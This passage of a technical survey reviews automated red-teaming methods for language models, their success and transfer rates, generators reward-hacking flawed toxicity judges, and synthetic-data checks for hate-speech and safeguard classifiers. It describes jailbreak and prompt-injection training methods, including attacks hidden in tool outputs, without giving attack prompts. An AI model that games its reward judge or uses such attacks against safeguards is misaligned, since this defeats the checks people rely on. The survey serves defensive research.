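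They first tested this with GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, as both generator and target. The generator added a few words to the beginning of a film review, and the target continued it. Novelty rewards produced about as many toxic continuations as ordinary reinforcement learning, but the prompts were much more varied. Against models that followed instructions, such as Dolly, novelty rewards produced both more toxic answers and more varied prompts. Another method, which rewarded variety in the target's answers, did not make the prompts much more varied. This makes sense because a prompt similar to earlier ones can still produce a new answer.

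Other teams got much worse results from novelty rewards when they used them as a baseline against safety-trained models. In one comparison, the baseline found no successful attacks on two of the targets. In another, its success rate averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 42 points across three training runs. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a rival's, so these comparisons may be unfair. But the pattern is plausible, because when almost every prompt fails, the generator can collect novelty rewards indefinitely by writing new prompts that don't work.

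### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, change the goal from finding the best attack to sampling all good attacks in proportion to their quality. They use a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a training method designed for this kind of sampling. The reward for a prompt is

R(x) = exp(average of log p(toxic) / β) × π_ref(x)^(1/γ)

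where p(toxic) is the judge's score for an answer, averaged over five answers in their experiments. The second factor again favours natural language. They set β to 0.1 and γ to 1, which in effect raises the judge's score to the tenth power. A prompt that always scores 0.9 should then appear about three times as often as an equally natural one that always scores 0.8.

The training loss for a prompt is

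(log [Z × π(x) / R(x)])²

where Z is a number that the system learns along with the generator. The loss is zero for every prompt only when π(x) = R(x)/Z, which means that the generator writes each prompt in proportion to its reward.

With γ at 1, this is the same kind of distribution as in the table above, except that the logarithm of the judge's score replaces the score. The advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning therefore probably comes more from how the generator explores than from its goal. The GFlowNet loss works for any prompt, so half the training can replay stored prompts and the rest can include unusually random ones. A good attack found early in training stays in the data even if the generator stops writing it.

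This worked well against weakly protected targets, but success fell sharply against safety-trained ones. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They took every prompt from the first stage that passed thresholds for both toxicity and naturalness, went back to the starting model, and trained it to imitate them all equally. Unlike the first stage, the second doesn't depend on a delicate balance between β and γ. Against Llama-2's chat version, it took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first.

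The next table shows attack success rates for generators trained against Gemma-2B. The success rate is the share of prompts that produced an answer the judge classified as harmful. The researchers also tested the same prompts on ten other models.

| Method | Gemma-2B | Ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 18% or 27% (the paper gives both) | 8–27% |
| Reinforcement learning for success | 98% | 0% on nine, 91% on one |
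| With novelty rewards | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 12% | 4–44% |
| GFlowNet, then retraining | 85% | 23–77% |

The generator trained only for attack success wrote nearly the same prompt every time, which almost always worked on Gemma-2B but was useless against nearly every other model. Without the second stage, the GFlowNet did worse on Gemma-2B than a small model shown some examples. The full method found attacks that transferred to every other model tested, and 65% of the prompts from a generator trained against Llama-2 also worked on GPT-4o.

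Variety also mattered for defence. Lee and colleagues trained copies of Gemma-2B to refuse each method's prompts. After training on the full GFlowNet method's prompts, the model gave harmful answers to only 4% of new prompts from the same generator and 2% of the few-shot prompts. After training on any other method's prompts, at least 81% of the GFlowNet attacks still worked. They checked that the model kept its general abilities, but not whether it had started to refuse harmless requests.

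### Learning from pairs of prompts

*Forewarned is Forearmed* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler training method in its ReverseGen system. The generator writes a batch of requests, and the researchers sort them into successes and failures based on the target's answers. They then pair successful attacks with failed ones and update the generator with DPO, which trains directly on better and worse examples. The improved generator writes the next batch, and the process runs for three rounds in total.

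Against Vicuna, the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter generator rose from 5% before the first round to 23%, 77% and finally 88%. Against Llama-2's chat version, it rose only from 0.5% to 8.5%. This difference fits the *TuCo* study's description of Vicuna as tuned only to follow instructions. The ReverseGen paper reports that its method found over 18 times as many failures in Llama-2 as earlier methods. For this generator, that ratio holds only when ReverseGen is compared with the untrained version, since an earlier method, novelty rewards, achieved 4.2%, about half of ReverseGen's rate.

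Against Llama-2, the generator's novelty score, which compares new prompts with those seen in training, fell from 35 to 2, although the paper describes the variety of the prompts as consistent across rounds. The increase in success seems to have come largely from repeating what had already worked.

Training the target model, Vicuna, on ReverseGen's prompts cut its average rate of harmful answers on three test sets from 10.9% to 0.7%. Using prompts from the untrained version of the generator instead cut the rate to 2.2%, so a team with little computing power could get most of the benefit without training a generator.

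### Separating the goals from the attacks

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI have a language model list many different goals for an attacker, then train a second model to achieve whichever goal it receives. Listing goals is easy because they don't have to work as attacks. The researchers either ask the model for new goals or convert an existing collection of harmful requests into goals.

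Each goal has its own yes-or-no question about the target's answer. If the goal is to make an assistant slip exercise advice into an unrelated reply, the question is whether the reply urges exercise. A language model answers the question, and its probability of "yes" becomes the reward. Having a separate question for each goal makes it possible to train on prompt injection. No general judge can exist for prompt injection, because the same exercise advice can be a fine answer to one user and a sign of a successful attack in a reply to another.

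The attacker also writes several attacks in a row for the same goal, and sees its earlier attempts each time. The full reward is a product:

R = success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

The similarity term applies only to the first attempt and keeps it close to a sample attack on the same goal, while the difference term applies to later attempts. Because the terms are multiplied together, an attacker cannot make up for a near-zero score on one with high scores on the others. Brevity matters because an attacker can easily make an attack look new by padding it with random text.

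Beutel and colleagues wanted the attacks to vary in tactics as well as subject. Two attacks that ask for a satirical article, one about theft and one about violence, have different subjects but use the same tactic. The researchers found the directions in which the goals' embeddings differ and subtracted the part of each attack's embedding that lies along them. The difference term compares only the remainder, which mostly reflects style.

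The attacker models were about the size of GPT-3.5, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. Each attacker started as a helpful-only model, because a safety-trained one might have refused to write attacks. The table shows results for attacks meant to elicit unsafe answers. The success rate is the share of attempts that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged, and higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks.

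| Method | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning for success | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| With novelty rewards | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Per-goal rewards | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Per-goal rewards, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, rewarding new styles | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The later methods succeed somewhat less often but produce much more varied attacks. However, the attacks often missed their assigned goals. The reward for success averaged the moderation score and the per-goal test, and the moderation score was easier to raise. An attacker told to get advice on one crime would often elicit something else that the classifier flagged. Only 15% of attacks succeeded with single attempts, and 3% with several, when measured by the per-goal tests alone.

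The prompt injection experiment avoided this problem because the per-goal test was the only measure of success. Prompting with an example succeeded 2% of the time, while the trained attackers succeeded 32% to 42% of the time with almost the same overall diversity. Their training used web pages and the test hid the attacks in data returned by software tools, so their training carried over to a new setting.

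### When the generator exploits the judge

A generator trained on a judge's scores can raise them by making the target misbehave or by eliciting answers that the judge scores wrongly. The second is a form of reward hacking and becomes more likely as the target gets safer.

Lee and colleagues used a hate speech classifier as the judge, which worked when the targets were GPT-2 and Dolly. But when the target was Llama-2's chat version, the GFlowNet exploited the classifier by learning to write requests to harm groups that don't exist. Llama-2 refused, but its refusals repeated the violent words in the requests. The classifier scored published examples of these refusals between 0.72 and 0.96, probably because of those words, while Meta's Llama Guard scored them at 0.02 or less. The other reinforcement learning methods also exploited the classifier, so the problem was not specific to GFlowNets.

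A safer target makes this worse because, as with the forum's classifier, precision falls when harmful examples are rare. Suppose a judge catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If a weak target answers 3,000 of 10,000 prompts harmfully, the judge flags those and 70 harmless answers, so only 2% of the rewards are mistakes. If a well-trained target gives 10 harmful answers, the judge flags those and about 100 harmless ones, so 91% of the rewards are mistakes and the generator mainly learns to write prompts whose harmless answers get flagged.

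Lee and colleagues switched to Llama Guard for all their safety-trained targets. This largely solved the problem, but some of the successes it counted were still not meaningful. In one published example, Llama Guard gave a score of 0.85 to an answer about the supposed benefits of making fake jackets for Australian shops that sell alcohol. The 65% success rate against GPT-4o probably includes some answers like this.

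When a judge is flawed, Perez and colleagues recommend having other classifiers or people confirm the cases it flags. A team can also score the finished attacks with a judge that wasn't used in training, since the generator can't have learned that judge's weaknesses. Beutel and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that narrow questions specific to each goal are harder to exploit than a general classifier.

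### Attacks without seed instructions

Many systems start from a fixed list of harmful requests and disguise or rewrite them, so their attacks cover much the same subjects as the list. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) work without such a list. They give Mistral Large a persona, such as an engineer or a pharmacist, and have it write a harmful request from that person's point of view. They chose this model because it follows instructions well and has relatively weak safety training.

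Running every request on several targets is slow, so Diao and colleagues did this only for a first batch, counting how many of six small models gave a harmful answer to each request. They trained a verifier to predict that number from the request alone, and sent requests with low predictions back to Mistral Large for rewriting. In one trial with 50,000 requests that had scored zero, a round of rewriting raised 135 to six and 483 to five. This yield of 1.2% is low, but the process requires only computing time.

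The finished collection has 820 "hard" prompts with a predicted score of six and 6,342 "medium" ones with a score of five. The hard set drew harmful answers from GPT-4o on 82% of prompts and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 44%. None of four human-written collections drew harmful answers on more than 8% of prompts from any of the eight models tested. Only 2% of the most effective personas had a negative attitude, and most were experts with a neutral or positive one.

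It is less clear how dangerous the answers were. When Diao and colleagues asked the models whether each prompt might lead to an unsafe answer, six of the eight identified fewer than 20% of the hard prompts as risky. They conclude that the prompts hide their intent well, but many prompts may instead be close to legitimate professional questions, and the judge, an updated version of Llama Guard, may have been too strict about the answers. The verifier was trained on labels of this kind, so selecting the prompts it scored highest would also select for the judge's mistakes, even though the generator was not trained on those scores. GPT-4o is the exception, because it identified 70% of the hard prompts as risky but still answered most of them harmfully, which suggests a real gap between what it can detect and how it responds.

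### One attacker for many goals

All these attackers were trained for particular kinds of harm, so each new concern requires more training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at NVIDIA to build an attacker that accepts any goal in plain language. The team was especially interested in faults that ordinary safety classifiers miss, such as writing malware or leaking data through web links.

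For each goal, a large model writes specific examples, possible disguises and a rubric for judging success. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, combines these into an attack, and a judge applies the rubric to the target's answer. A successful attack earns 1, an unsuccessful one earns 0, and output that contains no usable attack earns −0.2. Unlike OpenAI's attackers, Qwen3-8B had received safety training. If it refused to write an attack, it would presumably earn −0.2, so training on these rewards would discourage refusals.

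On the kinds of goals used in training, the attack success rate rose from 34% with the original Qwen3-8B to 85% with the trained attacker. On new kinds of goals, it rose from 21% to 29%, or to 38% with another version of the attacker. Different judges scored the two sets of goals, so 85% and 29% are not directly comparable. Still, much of what the attacker learned was specific to its training goals, since success rose by a factor of 2.5 on familiar kinds of goals and by less than 2 on new ones. Success on some of the new goals peaked early in training and then declined.

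Some of the zeros in the results occurred because the large model had rewritten a few new goals so heavily that the attacker was pursuing something the judge did not check for. Padmakumar and colleagues found little exploitation of the judge when they used many goals and rubrics, but saw more in early experiments that used one goal and one automatic detector. Adding a reward for variety improved the attacker in some training runs but made others collapse.

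### Producing a test set

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) proposes using generated attacks both to train models and to evaluate them, but a good set for one purpose can be bad for the other. Training data should target the weaknesses of the model being trained, but attacks chosen that way would make a comparison between models unfair. If a team tested models with the prompts that Lee and colleagues obtained by training only for success, Gemma-2B would fail 98% of the test and nine other models would pass all of it, which would show only which model the generator had been trained to attack.

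To test safety, *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) builds harmful requests from a public database of real incidents involving AI and algorithms. The incident record establishes that the harm is real, so the label does not depend on a model under test. Automatic checks then remove requests that have drifted off topic or lost their harmful intent. Two people reviewed 200 of the safety items, and both agreed with the automatic label on 93.5% of them.

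Three separate groups of models are used. The first gives feedback while the system writes prompts, the second helps select the best ones, and the third is evaluated on the finished test. If a share p of the second group handles a prompt safely, the prompt's difficulty is 1 − p and its separability is p(1 − p). Separability is 0 when all or none of the models handle the prompt safely, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the group splits evenly. The selection gives separability the most weight, and also favors prompts that differ from each other and from older tests. A training set doesn't need to exclude prompts that no model handles safely, and these may be its most valuable ones.

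Deniz and colleagues found that the new test separated models much better than the fixed test they compared it with. Safety scores on the new test ranged from 51.7% to 99.4%, a spread of 48 points, compared with 14 on the fixed test. The two tests' rankings of the models were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.016 on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Most of the disagreement came from the fixed test's average, which combined seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with two that check its output for harmful language. A model that refuses a lot does well on the first kind but writes little text for the second kind to score. With only the seven refusal tests, the correlation rose to 0.67.

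These scores do not estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the system selects prompts that many models get wrong. The choice of models for the second group could also disadvantage closely related models. Llama-3.3-70B came last, and the group included earlier Llama models. But it also included earlier Qwen models, and Qwen 3.5 scored 99.1%.

A test also has to be repeatable. Deniz and colleagues ran the whole process three times with fresh prompts, and the safety rankings had an average correlation of about 0.93. Developers may have trained on the old version of a test, deliberately or not, so it helps to be able to generate a new one. Diao and colleagues showed how much such training can affect results. After they trained Llama-3-8B to refuse 2,000 of their medium prompts, its rate of harmful answers fell from 70.4% to 0.4% on the hard set, which came from the same generator,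 but only from 45% to 19% on attacks from a different system.

A team that generates both training and test data should therefore use some generators only for tests. If it has just one generator, it can at least divide the goals between the training and test sets before writing any attacks, as Beutel and colleagues did for prompt injection. Dividing the finished prompts at random would put rewordings of the same attack in both sets.

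## Checking generated data for variety, correct labels and usefulness

Suppose the gardening forum has chosen a generator and used it to produce 5,000 insults. Before adopting them as training data, the forum needs to check whether they differ from one another, whether they are insults, and whether a classifier trained on them does better on posts that people wrote. The first two checks are quick and can rule a dataset out. Only the third can show that the data is worth using, because varied and correctly labelled text sometimes makes a classifier worse.

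### Measuring variety

Three harmless sentences are enough to show how the usual measures work:

- A: My tomatoes need more water.
- B: My tomatoes need more sun.
- C: These plants are terribly thirsty.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams in a collection divided by the total number. Sentences A and B together have ten words, six of them different, so they score 6/10 for single words. If we count only runs within a single sentence, they score 5/8 for runs of two words, 4/6 for three and 3/4 for four. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), a comparison of such measures, adds the four scores, which here gives 2.64 out of a possible 4.

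The compression ratio is the size of a text divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. These programs replace a repeated stretch of text with a short pointer to its earlier appearance, so a higher ratio means more repetition. A and B take up 55 characters, including the space between them. If a simple program replaces the second "My tomatoes need more" and the space after it (22 characters) with a three-character pointer, 36 characters remain, and the ratio is 55/36, or 1.53.

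Mean pairwise embedding distance measures how much texts differ in meaning. It is the cosine distance between two texts' embeddings, which farthest point sampling also uses, averaged over every pair of texts. For example, if the distance is 0.4 between texts A and B, 0.1 between A and C, and 0.5 between B and C, the mean is 0.33.

| Pair | Distinct n-grams | Compression ratio | Embedding distance |
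|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.64 | 1.53 | 0.4 |
| A and C | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.1 |

The first two measures rate A and C as completely different because they share no words, although both say that the plants need watering. A list of random words would also score very well on both. Embedding distance detects the paraphrase but can miss plain copying. If a set of 1,000 posts consisted of two unrelated sentences, each copied 500 times, its mean distance would be about 0.5, which is higher than for A, B and C. Gzip searches only about the last 32,000 characters, so it misses repeats that are further apart.

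All three measures can miss repeated grammar. "Your roses want extra shade" shares no words with A but follows the same pattern of possessive, noun, verb, adjective and noun. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) finds such patterns by replacing each word with its part of speech and compressing the result. In the comparison of measures, this version of the compression ratio best separated journalists' news summaries from model-written ones.

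Text length distorts most of these scores. In the same comparison, full news articles had a compression ratio of 2.62 and the much shorter human-written summaries had 2.28, so a longer text can look more repetitive whoever wrote it. *SPA* (2026), a study of teaching models new facts, controls for length by dropping texts under 100 words and cutting the rest to exactly 100. This makes the scores comparable but hides any repetition near the end of a long text. Papers also differ in which way round they define the ratio, and in *SPA* a lower value means more repetition.

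Whether generated text looks varied can depend on the measure used. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, had models answer the questions in the Dolly dataset and compared their answers with the human ones. On a measure of shared wording, where higher means more varied, the human answers scored 89.2 and the models' answers 79.6. The mean embedding distances were almost the same, at 0.97 and 0.95, so a team that checked only embeddings would have largely missed the difference in variety.

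Larger generators did not produce more varied data than smaller ones in that study, but combining several generators helped. Llama models trained on answers from several models predicted human writing better than those trained only on their own answers, though some of the benefit may come from not training a model on its own output. Using several generators also worked better in the PersonaHate experiments, which did not have this confound.

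A good variety score is weak evidence that data is useful. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, generated training data for fact-checking and question answering. For one fact-checking dataset, 5.5% of the generated claims were duplicates, compared with 20.3% of the human ones, but the human data produced the better model. Increasing variety can also make other qualities worse, which is why activation steering was useful only within a narrow range.

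### Checking the labels

When a model is asked for an insult, its output is labelled as an insult, but the model may have written something else. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024), in *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, measured how large this problem could be with an older model, GPT-3 Curie. For each of six datasets, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on the toxic texts and another on the harmless ones, then generated about 40,000 texts with each copy. They discarded any text that a classifier labelled differently from the copy's training data, or labelled with less than 70% confidence.

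For the Davidson dataset, only 1,521 of 42,540 supposedly toxic texts (about 4%) passed the check, compared with 57% for the best of the six datasets. Most harmless texts passed. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz suspect that a harm filter in GPT-3 kept the toxic texts mild.

A filter like this can remove useful examples along with the bad ones. The filtering classifier was trained on the original human data, so it kept texts that such a classifier could already recognise with confidence. It was more likely to discard unfamiliar kinds of insult, which could be the most useful for training the next classifier, leaving data that would look very clean but add little.

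People therefore need to read a random sample, including some of the rejected texts. For a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence, the sample size is at most

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

Zhang and colleagues used this calculation to choose a sample of 400 texts for each human check of PersonaHate. That sample is large enough to estimate overall accuracy, but an even split across 34 identity groups leaves about 12 texts per group. The margin of error for each group is then roughly 28 percentage points, so the check could not show that the labels were poor for any particular group.

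### Training on machine-written toxicity

Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, directly tested whether generated data was useful for training a detoxification model. Such a model learns from pairs of toxic and neutral sentences with the same meaning. People had written both halves of the pairs in an existing dataset, ParaDetox, and the researchers asked whether a language model could write the toxic half.

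The researchers took neutral sentences from the neutral half of ParaDetox and from the negative reviews in SST-2, a collection of film reviews. Five generators from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Cogito families rewrote each source in toxic language. The researchers had altered the generators' internal activations to stop them refusing, and used a sampling method meant to increase variety. They then trained BART, a smaller model often used for rewriting, to turn the toxic sentences back into the neutral ones. They trained ten BART models on synthetic toxicity, one for each combination of generator and source, and one on the human pairs.

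All eleven models rewrote the same human-written test sentences from ParaDetox. Automatic scorers rated each rewrite for non-toxicity, preservation of meaning and fluency. The joint score multiplies the three ratings for each sentence and averages the results, so a model cannot score well by removing the offensive content and losing the meaning with it.

| Writer of the toxic half | Neutral source | Non-toxic | Meaning kept | Fluency | Joint score | Distinct insults in training data |
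|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | ParaDetox | 0.889 | 0.634 | 0.865 | 0.481 | 390 |
| Llama 3 (smaller) | ParaDetox | 0.827 | 0.620 | 0.854 | 0.434 | 342 |
| Llama 3 (larger) | ParaDetox | 0.850 | 0.634 | 0.844 | 0.451 | 293 |
| Qwen3 (smaller) | ParaDetox | 0.794 | 0.645 | 0.847 | 0.428 | 320 |
| Qwen3 (larger) | ParaDetox | 0.863 | 0.623 | 0.854 | 0.455 | 367 |
| Cogito | ParaDetox | 0.868 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.459 | 310 |
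| Llama 3 (smaller) | SST-2 | 0.864 | 0.481 | 0.764 | 0.322 | 353 |
| Llama 3 (larger) | SST-2 | 0.826 | 0.559 | 0.794 | 0.362 | 326 |
| Qwen3 (smaller) | SST-2 | 0.812 | 0.544 | 0.800 | 0.349 | 363 |
| Qwen3 (larger) | SST-2 | 0.868 | 0.490 | 0.787 | 0.338 | 386 |
| Cogito | SST-2 | 0.875 | 0.472 | 0.801 | 0.334 | 371 |

Human data outperformed synthetic data in every comparison. The best synthetic set came within 5% of the human data's joint score, and the worst fell 33% short. The paper also reports a side-by-side comparison that it calls a human evaluation, although the judge was GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 chose the model trained on human data in 51% to 62% of the cases that were not ties.

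### Whether vocabulary explains the loss

Pletenev and colleagues blame the synthetic data's narrow vocabulary. The human data contained 390 distinct insults, more than any synthetic set, and the generators relied heavily on a few. The larger Qwen3 model used one swear word 15,413 times, while the most common swear word in the human data appeared 6,080 times. A model trained on such synthetic data might learn to remove little besides that one word.

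The table only weakly supports this explanation. The SST-2 sets had more distinct insults on average than the ParaDetox sets (360 against 326) but much lower joint scores (0.341 against 0.445). One SST-2 set had 386 insults, almost as many as the human data, and scored 0.338. Within each source, sets with more insults did not tend to score higher either (the correlation was −0.06 for ParaDetox and −0.52 for SST-2), though five models are too few to establish a trend.

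A count of distinct insults doesn't measure how evenly a generator uses them, so overuse could still do harm when the count is high. But the larger Qwen3 used one word 15,413 times and still beat the smaller Llama 3, whose most frequent word appeared only 8,223 times, on both sources. The prompt, the only one Pletenev and colleagues tried, may also have encouraged this repetition because it asked for profanity where possible.

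The separate ratings suggest two different problems. The models trained on ParaDetox sentences kept the meaning about as well as the human-trained model, and scored lower overall mainly because they left more toxicity in the text. Limited vocabulary could plausibly cause that. The models trained on SST-2 removed toxicity about as well as the other models trained on synthetic data, but their average for keeping the meaning was 0.51, compared with 0.63 for the ParaDetox sets. Pletenev and colleagues suggest that adding abuse to an already negative review often distorts what it says, so BART would have learned from pairs whose meanings did not match. Film reviews also differ from the online comments in the test. Without human-written toxic versions of the reviews for comparison, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the generators' mistakes from that of the change of subject.

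Researchers could test the vocabulary explanation directly by replacing some of the overused swear words in the generated sentences with a wider range, leaving the rest of the text unchanged, and retraining the model. If the model improved, the narrow vocabulary would be at least part of the cause.

Moskovskiy and Pletenev had also worked on the opposite arrangement, in which people supply the toxic sentences and models write the neutral ones. In *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) trained a multilingual model on 400 pairs per language, using either human-written pairs or pairs in which a model wrote the neutral sentence. The joint scores were 0.460 for synthetic data and 0.446 for human data in German, 0.402 and 0.344 in Spanish, and 0.475 and 0.472 in Russian, with the synthetic scores averaged over ten different subsets.

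The synthetic pairs had an advantage on the final score, because Moskovskiy and colleagues had used two of its component measures to select the best rewrites. But GPT-4o also chose the output of the model trained on 400 synthetic pairs per language in 58% of comparisons. A detoxification model has to handle text written by real people, so it makes sense to keep human text as the input in each training pair and generate the output.

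### Replacing human data and adding to it

The BART experiment measured how much was lost when generated text replaced the human toxic sentences, but a team that already has human data usually wants to know whether adding generated text would improve its results. Generated examples that are individually worse than human ones can still help when added, because they are cheap to produce and may cover something the human data lacks. Examples that work well as a replacement can also add nothing, if they only repeat what a model already learns from the human data.

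Ashok and May gradually replaced human data with synthetic data while keeping the training set the same size. On most of their eight datasets, performance fell only slightly until about 90% of the data was synthetic, then dropped sharply. In sets of 5,000 synthetic examples, replacing 125 with human examples reliably improved performance.

They also estimated how many more synthetic examples would match the gain from adding 200 human ones. To do this, they fitted a curve, y = a₀ + a₁ log(x), where y is the performance of a model trained on x synthetic examples. The estimate varied widely between datasets, with an average of more than 17,000 for one and a median of 237 for another.

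Neither task involved abuse. Ashok and May cite earlier work finding synthetic data less useful for more subjective tasks, so the loss could be greater for hate speech, where people often disagree about the labels. The prompts for their generator also included human examples, so even the "purely synthetic" sets depended on some human data.

Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz tested both replacement and addition on toxic language. Adding all the filtered text to the original data generally lowered scores on the four English hate speech datasets. For example, the F1 score of the HateBERT classifier on Davidson fell from 92.6 to 84.2. But the filter had left about 27 harmless texts for every toxic one, so adding them also changed the balance of the training set.

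Adding only enough generated text to even out the two classes helped with patronising language, where the best F1 rose from 71.8 to 73.7. On Stormfront, a dataset from a white supremacist forum, it raised HateBERT's F1 from 71.2 to 78.9. Balancing the classes by discarding surplus harmless texts instead, with no generated text, raised it to 83.6.

Training on synthetic text alone did significantly worse on three datasets in at least one version of the test. The lack of a significant difference elsewhere is only weak evidence that the synthetic data was as good, because the test used just five splits of the data and a very strict threshold. In one Stormfront comparison, F1 fell from 70.5 to 50.7 and the drop still did not count as significant. These results are mostly of historical interest, since current open models write hateful text far more readily than this version of GPT-3 did.

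Results from newer studies also conflict. In *Artificial Conversations, Real Results* (2025), a model fine-tuned on synthetic data did better than the others tested, even on real job descriptions. In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026), Nge, Su and colleagues added copies of existing posts altered with swapped words, spelling mistakes and paraphrases. The accuracy of DistilBERT, a small language model, fell from 69.4% to 55.1% on a dataset with a lot of implicit hate (hate expressed without openly abusive words). But its F1, averaged over the classes, rose from 0.44 to 0.53. A classifier that starts to flag a rare class can lose accuracy while becoming more useful, so neither measure is enough alone.

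The largest gain in that study is doubtful. After augmentation, the accuracy of a simple word-count classifier on Stormfront rose from 89.7% to 98.2%. Its accuracy and average F1 were also identical to three decimals on all four datasets, as expected if the test data were evenly balanced. The original datasets were not balanced, which suggests that the test data included altered copies. If so, the classifier may have been tested on different versions of posts in its training data.

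### Adding implicit hate to selected examples

Where a team adds generated text can matter as much as how much it adds. In *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) wanted to use ordinary hate speech data to train a classifier to detect implicit hate. They had Llama 3 rewrite about 51,000 openly harmful posts in veiled language, which took 136 hours. BERT failed to learn from the rewrites, whether they added them to the original posts or used them as replacements.

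The researchers think the data contained too many examples that even people would struggle to recognise as harmful. One rewrite said only that people from a certain country need to take more responsibility. Each rewrite also kept the *harmful* label of its original, so a rewrite that was no longer hateful would still have been labelled harmful.

The method that worked was more selective. Almohaimeed and colleagues wrote 500 carefully checked test examples with GPT-4o's help, trained a classifier and noted which examples it got wrong. For each mistake, they found the 10 or 20 training posts closest to it in meaning whose label matched the classifier's wrong answer. They tried deleting these "influential" posts, having GPT-4o relabel them, or relabelling them and adding veiled rewrites.

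All three approaches usually improved results on implicit hate, but little of the improvement came from the generated text. The paper's headline gain of 12.9 points, from an F1 of 0.355 to 0.484, came from deleting posts. Across the four training datasets and three implicit hate tests, relabelling alone raised F1 by an average of 4.4 points, and adding the rewrites raised it by another 0.1. The rewrites helped the classifier catch more implicit hate, with recall rising in nine of the 11 comparisons for which the paper gives both figures, but they also led to more false alarms, which cancelled out most of the benefit in F1.

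The work was still useful, because the team found bad labels in the human data while looking for places to add generated data. In one of the four training datasets, nearly half of the posts were influential. A forum that finds bad labels in its own data should fix them before it generates any data.

### A minimum test

The gardening forum can use 2,000 posts that people have written and labelled to test both replacing such posts with generated ones and adding generated ones to them. Before it generates anything, it should set aside 1,000 of the posts for testing, and never show them to the generator or use them to choose a prompt. Recent posts are best for testing, since the generator may have seen older public ones in training. The forum then trains the same classifier on four sets, each half insults and half harmless posts.

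| Training set | Human posts | Generated posts |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 1,000 | 0 |
| Synthetic | 0 | 1,000 |
| Mixed | 500 | 500 |
| Supplemented | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first three sets are the same size, so comparing them shows what the forum loses by replacing some or all of its human posts. Comparing the supplemented set with the real one shows whether adding generated posts helps. Keeping the classes balanced in every set avoids the confusion in the Stormfront result. The forum should repeat each run with several random selections of posts, as Moskovskiy and colleagues did, because a one- or two-point lead in a single run may be luck.

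An evaluation should also report precision and recall separately for each group that the insults target. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) warns that generated abuse often reflects a model's tendency to avoid certain kinds of harm, and an average can hide the resulting gaps. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 had an overall F1 of 85.5% on one hate speech benchmark, but 92.8% for texts about Christians and 63.5% for texts about straight people. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) analyzes augmentation separately for each group and also uses HateCheck, a suite of test cases for particular weaknesses.

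Scores by group need a larger test set than an overall score does. If the classifier catches 80% of 50 insults aimed at one group, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. With 200 insults, it is just under six. If the test set has only a few dozen insults aimed at a group, the forum could not tell a real improvement from chance and would first have to collect more human-written posts about that group.

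## Training a safeguard classifier on generated data

The gardening forum can collect real insults to compare with its generated ones. A company that wants to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons has few real examples to learn from, so it relies on generated ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this. Its system has an input classifier, which reads the user's request, and an output classifier, which reads the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway.

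### From written rules to training examples

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that describe permitted and restricted content. The gardening forum's version might restrict mockery of another member's garden, and permit complaints about one's own garden and advice about slugs. The rules guide the generator as follows:

1. A helpful-only model writes requests that cover every category in the rules.
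2. The same model writes both harmful and harmless answers to each request.
3. Another language model removes stray refusals. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, and a refusal left among the harmful answers would teach the output classifier to flag refusals.
4. Automatic tools translate and paraphrase the examples, vary the system prompt, or restyle the examples as known kinds of attack. They can also combine these changes. The meaning stays the same, so the label should too.
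5. In automated red teaming, the helpful-only model reads descriptions of known attack techniques and writes new attacks around the requests from step 1.

The training set also includes ordinary harmless requests and answers from outside contractors. When a new threat appears, the team can add a rule and generate more data without collecting examples by hand.

Automated red teaming improved the first version of the classifiers, but Sharma and colleagues left it out of a later version. The supposedly harmless examples it generated were so close to the restricted categories that they made the labels less reliable. The researchers recommend checking that each generated attack draws a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

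The classifiers are fine-tuned language models, and those that started from a base model worked best. Those that started from a helpful-only model did worse, as did those that started from a safety-trained assistant, probably because the assistant already treated a broader range of content as harmful.

### Harmless near-neighbours

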